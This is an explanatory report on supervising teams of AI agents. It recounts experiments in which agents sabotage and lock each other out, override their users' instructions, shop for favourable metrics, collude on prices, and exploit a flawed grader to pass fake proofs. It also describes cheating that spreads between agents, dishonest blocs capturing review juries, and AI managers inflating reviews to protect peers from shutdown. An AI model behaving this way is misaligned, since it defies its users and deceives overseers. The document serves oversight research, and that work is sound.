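If human review is the bottleneck, a company can speed up its work by letting agents supervise each other. Human organisations also supervise themselves, because no manager can check everything. They separate duties so that one person orders supplies and another approves the payment, which means a thief needs an accomplice. Colleagues review each other's work and lose standing if they approve bad work. An employee who sees something wrong can object, or bypass her boss and report it to an auditor or a regulator.

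Separating duties is in one way easier with agents, since a developer can set permissions that stop a reviewer from editing the work. But separation protects an organisation partly because the second person may refuse to go along, and a second copy of the same model will often make the same choice as the first. Researchers can test whether agents object when they should. Reputation carries over less well from human teams, since an agent that starts fresh on every job has none. A developer can keep a track record for the model as a whole, but this won't identify a single copy that has gone wrong.

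### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic tested what agents do when they can't all carry out their orders. It told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The copies had four hours, and none knew about the others at first.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own software. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or nothing was settled.

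Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of those runs one agent locked the others out and only later let them back in. Even a temporary lockout could do damage on a system with real customers.

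In many of the truces, the agents acted as one would hope employees would, apologising in writing, removing their harmful code and asking a person to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The other two agents accepted defeat and dropped their users' instructions.

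A contest is much better than sabotage, and it may have picked the best language. But the users hadn't agreed to it, and they may have chosen their languages for reasons other than speed. A user whose staff know only Go would end up with a program they can't maintain. The settlement could also hide the original mistake of three people giving incompatible orders. So an overseer can't assume that all is well just because the agents agree.

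### Collusion without a private channel

Agreement is a bigger problem when the agents are supposed to compete. Suppose three shops buy an item for $10 each, and 30 customers buy from whichever shop is cheapest. If all three charge $16, each sells ten items and earns $60. A shop that cuts its price to $15 gets every customer and earns $150, until the others follow. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards $10 and their profits towards zero, so all three would earn more by keeping the price high.

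Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game of this kind and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents selling goods could drift into keeping prices high, even without a channel for arranging it. High prices are stronger evidence of collusion than matching prices, since fierce competition also drives sellers to the same price. Warning the agents not to collude was often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced the warning.

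Copies may find this especially easy, because each can guess what the others will do from what it would do itself. But similarity doesn't always produce cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players gain by cooperating but are tempted to betray each other, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same moment and lowered everyone's score.

An engineering team could collude in a similar way. If an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it both get credit for finished work, both benefit when the reviewer approves everything, and neither has to suggest it. Banning private messages wouldn't prevent this, but crediting the reviewer for the errors it finds might, if somebody checks that the errors are real.

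### Agents that behave worse in a team

Behaviour that is harmless in one agent can also cause problems when many agents do it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

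A team may also do things that its members would refuse to do alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents and teams on the same business tasks, each with an ethical problem built in. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from loans, and its data showed that poorer customers were the most profitable because they kept extending their loans and paying fees. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to exploit them and proposed fairer products. A team running the same model proposed targeting low-income areas and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

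People rated 74 proposals from ten such tasks without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 for ethics, and the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did what the client asked, about 78% of the gap in the automatic ethics scores remained.

Dividing the work seems to have been one cause. An agent that only had to make financial projections didn't consider who would pay the fees, while a single agent saw the whole plan. Another cause was that when some agents raised ethical concerns by email, the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. This happens in companies too, but an employee whose colleagues ignore her can usually tell someone else.

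The effect depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in the consultancy tasks and in a task about treating hospital patients. The gap stayed the same size in a task about recommending news, where false stories attracted more readers. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap for OpenAI's models, although for GPT-4.1 this was because single agents also scored badly. So a team doesn't have to behave worse than its members do alone, but a developer can't find out whether it does by testing one agent. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, makes the same point more generally and complains that AI companies publish very few safety tests that involve several agents.

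### Cheats and whistleblowers

In the formalization projects, agents could safely build on each other's proofs because Lean had checked them. Google DeepMind's experiment shows what can happen when the check is flawed (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*; summarized in detail by Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 472*). According to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, the researchers had wanted to study collaboration and hadn't planned to test for cheating.

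In one experiment, researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, ranging from simple exercises to open problems. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. An automatic grader checked each proof, and those that passed went into the library for all the agents to read. The agents were told that cheating was forbidden and that the researchers would detect it.

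In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it pass without a real proof. Other agents saw the trick in the library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the remaining 34 problems.

| What the agents did | Share of agents |
|:--|:--|
| Used the trick | 9% |
| Hesitated at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
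| Never noticed | 62% |

The agents that changed their minds did so for reasons familiar from human workplaces. They saw fake proofs being accepted and concluded that the warning was a bluff. A problem also disappeared from the list once any agent had passed it, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on.

The 38 agents that knew about the trick were all copies of one model, yet 24 objected, so copies can disagree about right and wrong once their contexts differ. One objector stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored order, and another protested on the public board. Several agents, including some that had cheated, suggested repairs to the grader. People often keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, but that fear may be less of an obstacle for agents.

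The objections achieved nothing. The agents had a channel for complaints, but nobody read it during the run, and the agents had no power to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or punish whoever had submitted it. The percentages come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat or object in general.

### Why a warning can come too late

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled experiments on how cheating spreads. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They could report the faulty test or break their instructions by writing a program that passed it. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that most of the experiments used. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

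| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|:--|:--|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

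Catching a cheat doesn't undo its influence if the other agents can still read it. The same warning also worked far better before the system had accepted the cheat than after. Vaid suggests that a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

Starting again with a fresh agent may help too. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

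These experiments put unusual pressure on the agents, since honest work could never be accepted. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in a study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Who should judge the agents

According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), a second Google DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, tested giving honest agents some power, using 100 agents and 71 conjectures in more than 200 simulations. Most of the agents ran newer Gemini 4 models. When the agents had no tools for enforcing the rules, 44 to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. Agents given these tools retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender, without punishing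 any honest agent.

This broke down when about half of the agents formed a dishonest bloc, which could take over the juries and expel honest agents. Suppose a jury has seven members drawn at random and decides by majority. If 14% of agents are dishonest, as in the first experiment, they hold a majority on about 1% of juries. At 30%, they hold a majority on 13%, and at 50%, on half. Corrupting half the staff of a human organisation would take a lot of recruiting. Agents that are copies of one another might all turn dishonest at the same time for the same reason, so a large bloc is a more realistic danger among them than among human staff.

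Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents held up better. Independence matters even more if there is only one judge. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society of agents from three organisations. When a dishonest organisation ran the central complaints system, it upheld all 55 of its own false reports and punished an innocent agent each time. No innocent agents were punished under the other arrangements.

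A reviewer can catch cheating even when it runs the same model as the workers. In one of Vaid's experiments, the reviewer and the workers all ran GPT-5.6 Luna, and the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The rule was explicit, and the reviewer had read the code. Such a reviewer helps less when it shares the workers' blind spots or doesn't really check their work. In Shen and colleagues' news task, one agent designed a method that maximised misinformation, and another agent approved it without comment despite having built a more balanced method itself.

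Loyalty between agents might also be a problem. Fortune (2026) describes research from two University of California campuses suggesting that AI managers may inflate other agents' reviews when a bad review could get those agents shut down. However, Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) notes that some critics blame the experiment's design for this result. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, which makes sense, though models from different companies also share many errors.

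### More work than people can read

People could avoid these problems by reviewing the code themselves, but agents produce too much of it. A reviewer who checked 300 lines an hour would need more than three years of full-time work to get through the 1.9 million lines that Anthropic's agents wrote in 28.7 hours for Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean proof checker made that review unnecessary, but most software has no equivalent.

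METR (2026) faced this problem when it examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable".

Reading a random sample of changes is a good way to find common mistakes. If 1% of 10,000 changes contain the same mistake, someone who reads 300 of them has a 95% chance of seeing it. If only one change contains it, the chance is 3%. Copies of an agent tend to repeat each other's mistakes, which makes those mistakes easier to find by sampling. A rare but disastrous change would probably still get through, so people should read every change to the most sensitive parts of a system.

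Teams also leave evidence that a single agent doesn't, because agents with separate contexts have to write to each other and an overseer can read their messages. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes other written evidence more useful. Messages can be wrong, but an overseer can check them against the files. In CooperBench, for example, an agent reported adding a parameter that wasn't in the merged code.

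*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes that each agent keep a signed record of its conversations that nobody can secretly alter. Inspectors could then check several records together for collusion that no single agent would notice, and take away an offender's access. Such records are easier to use when agents have separate roles, because inspectors can see which agent wrote a change and which one approved it.

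A complaints channel that somebody reads is probably the safeguard that takes the least work. In the first DeepMind experiment, one person watching such a channel could have stopped the run and repaired the grader. That person would have to check the complaints, because some will be mistaken or dishonest, but checking one disputed proof takes far less time than supervising a hundred agents.
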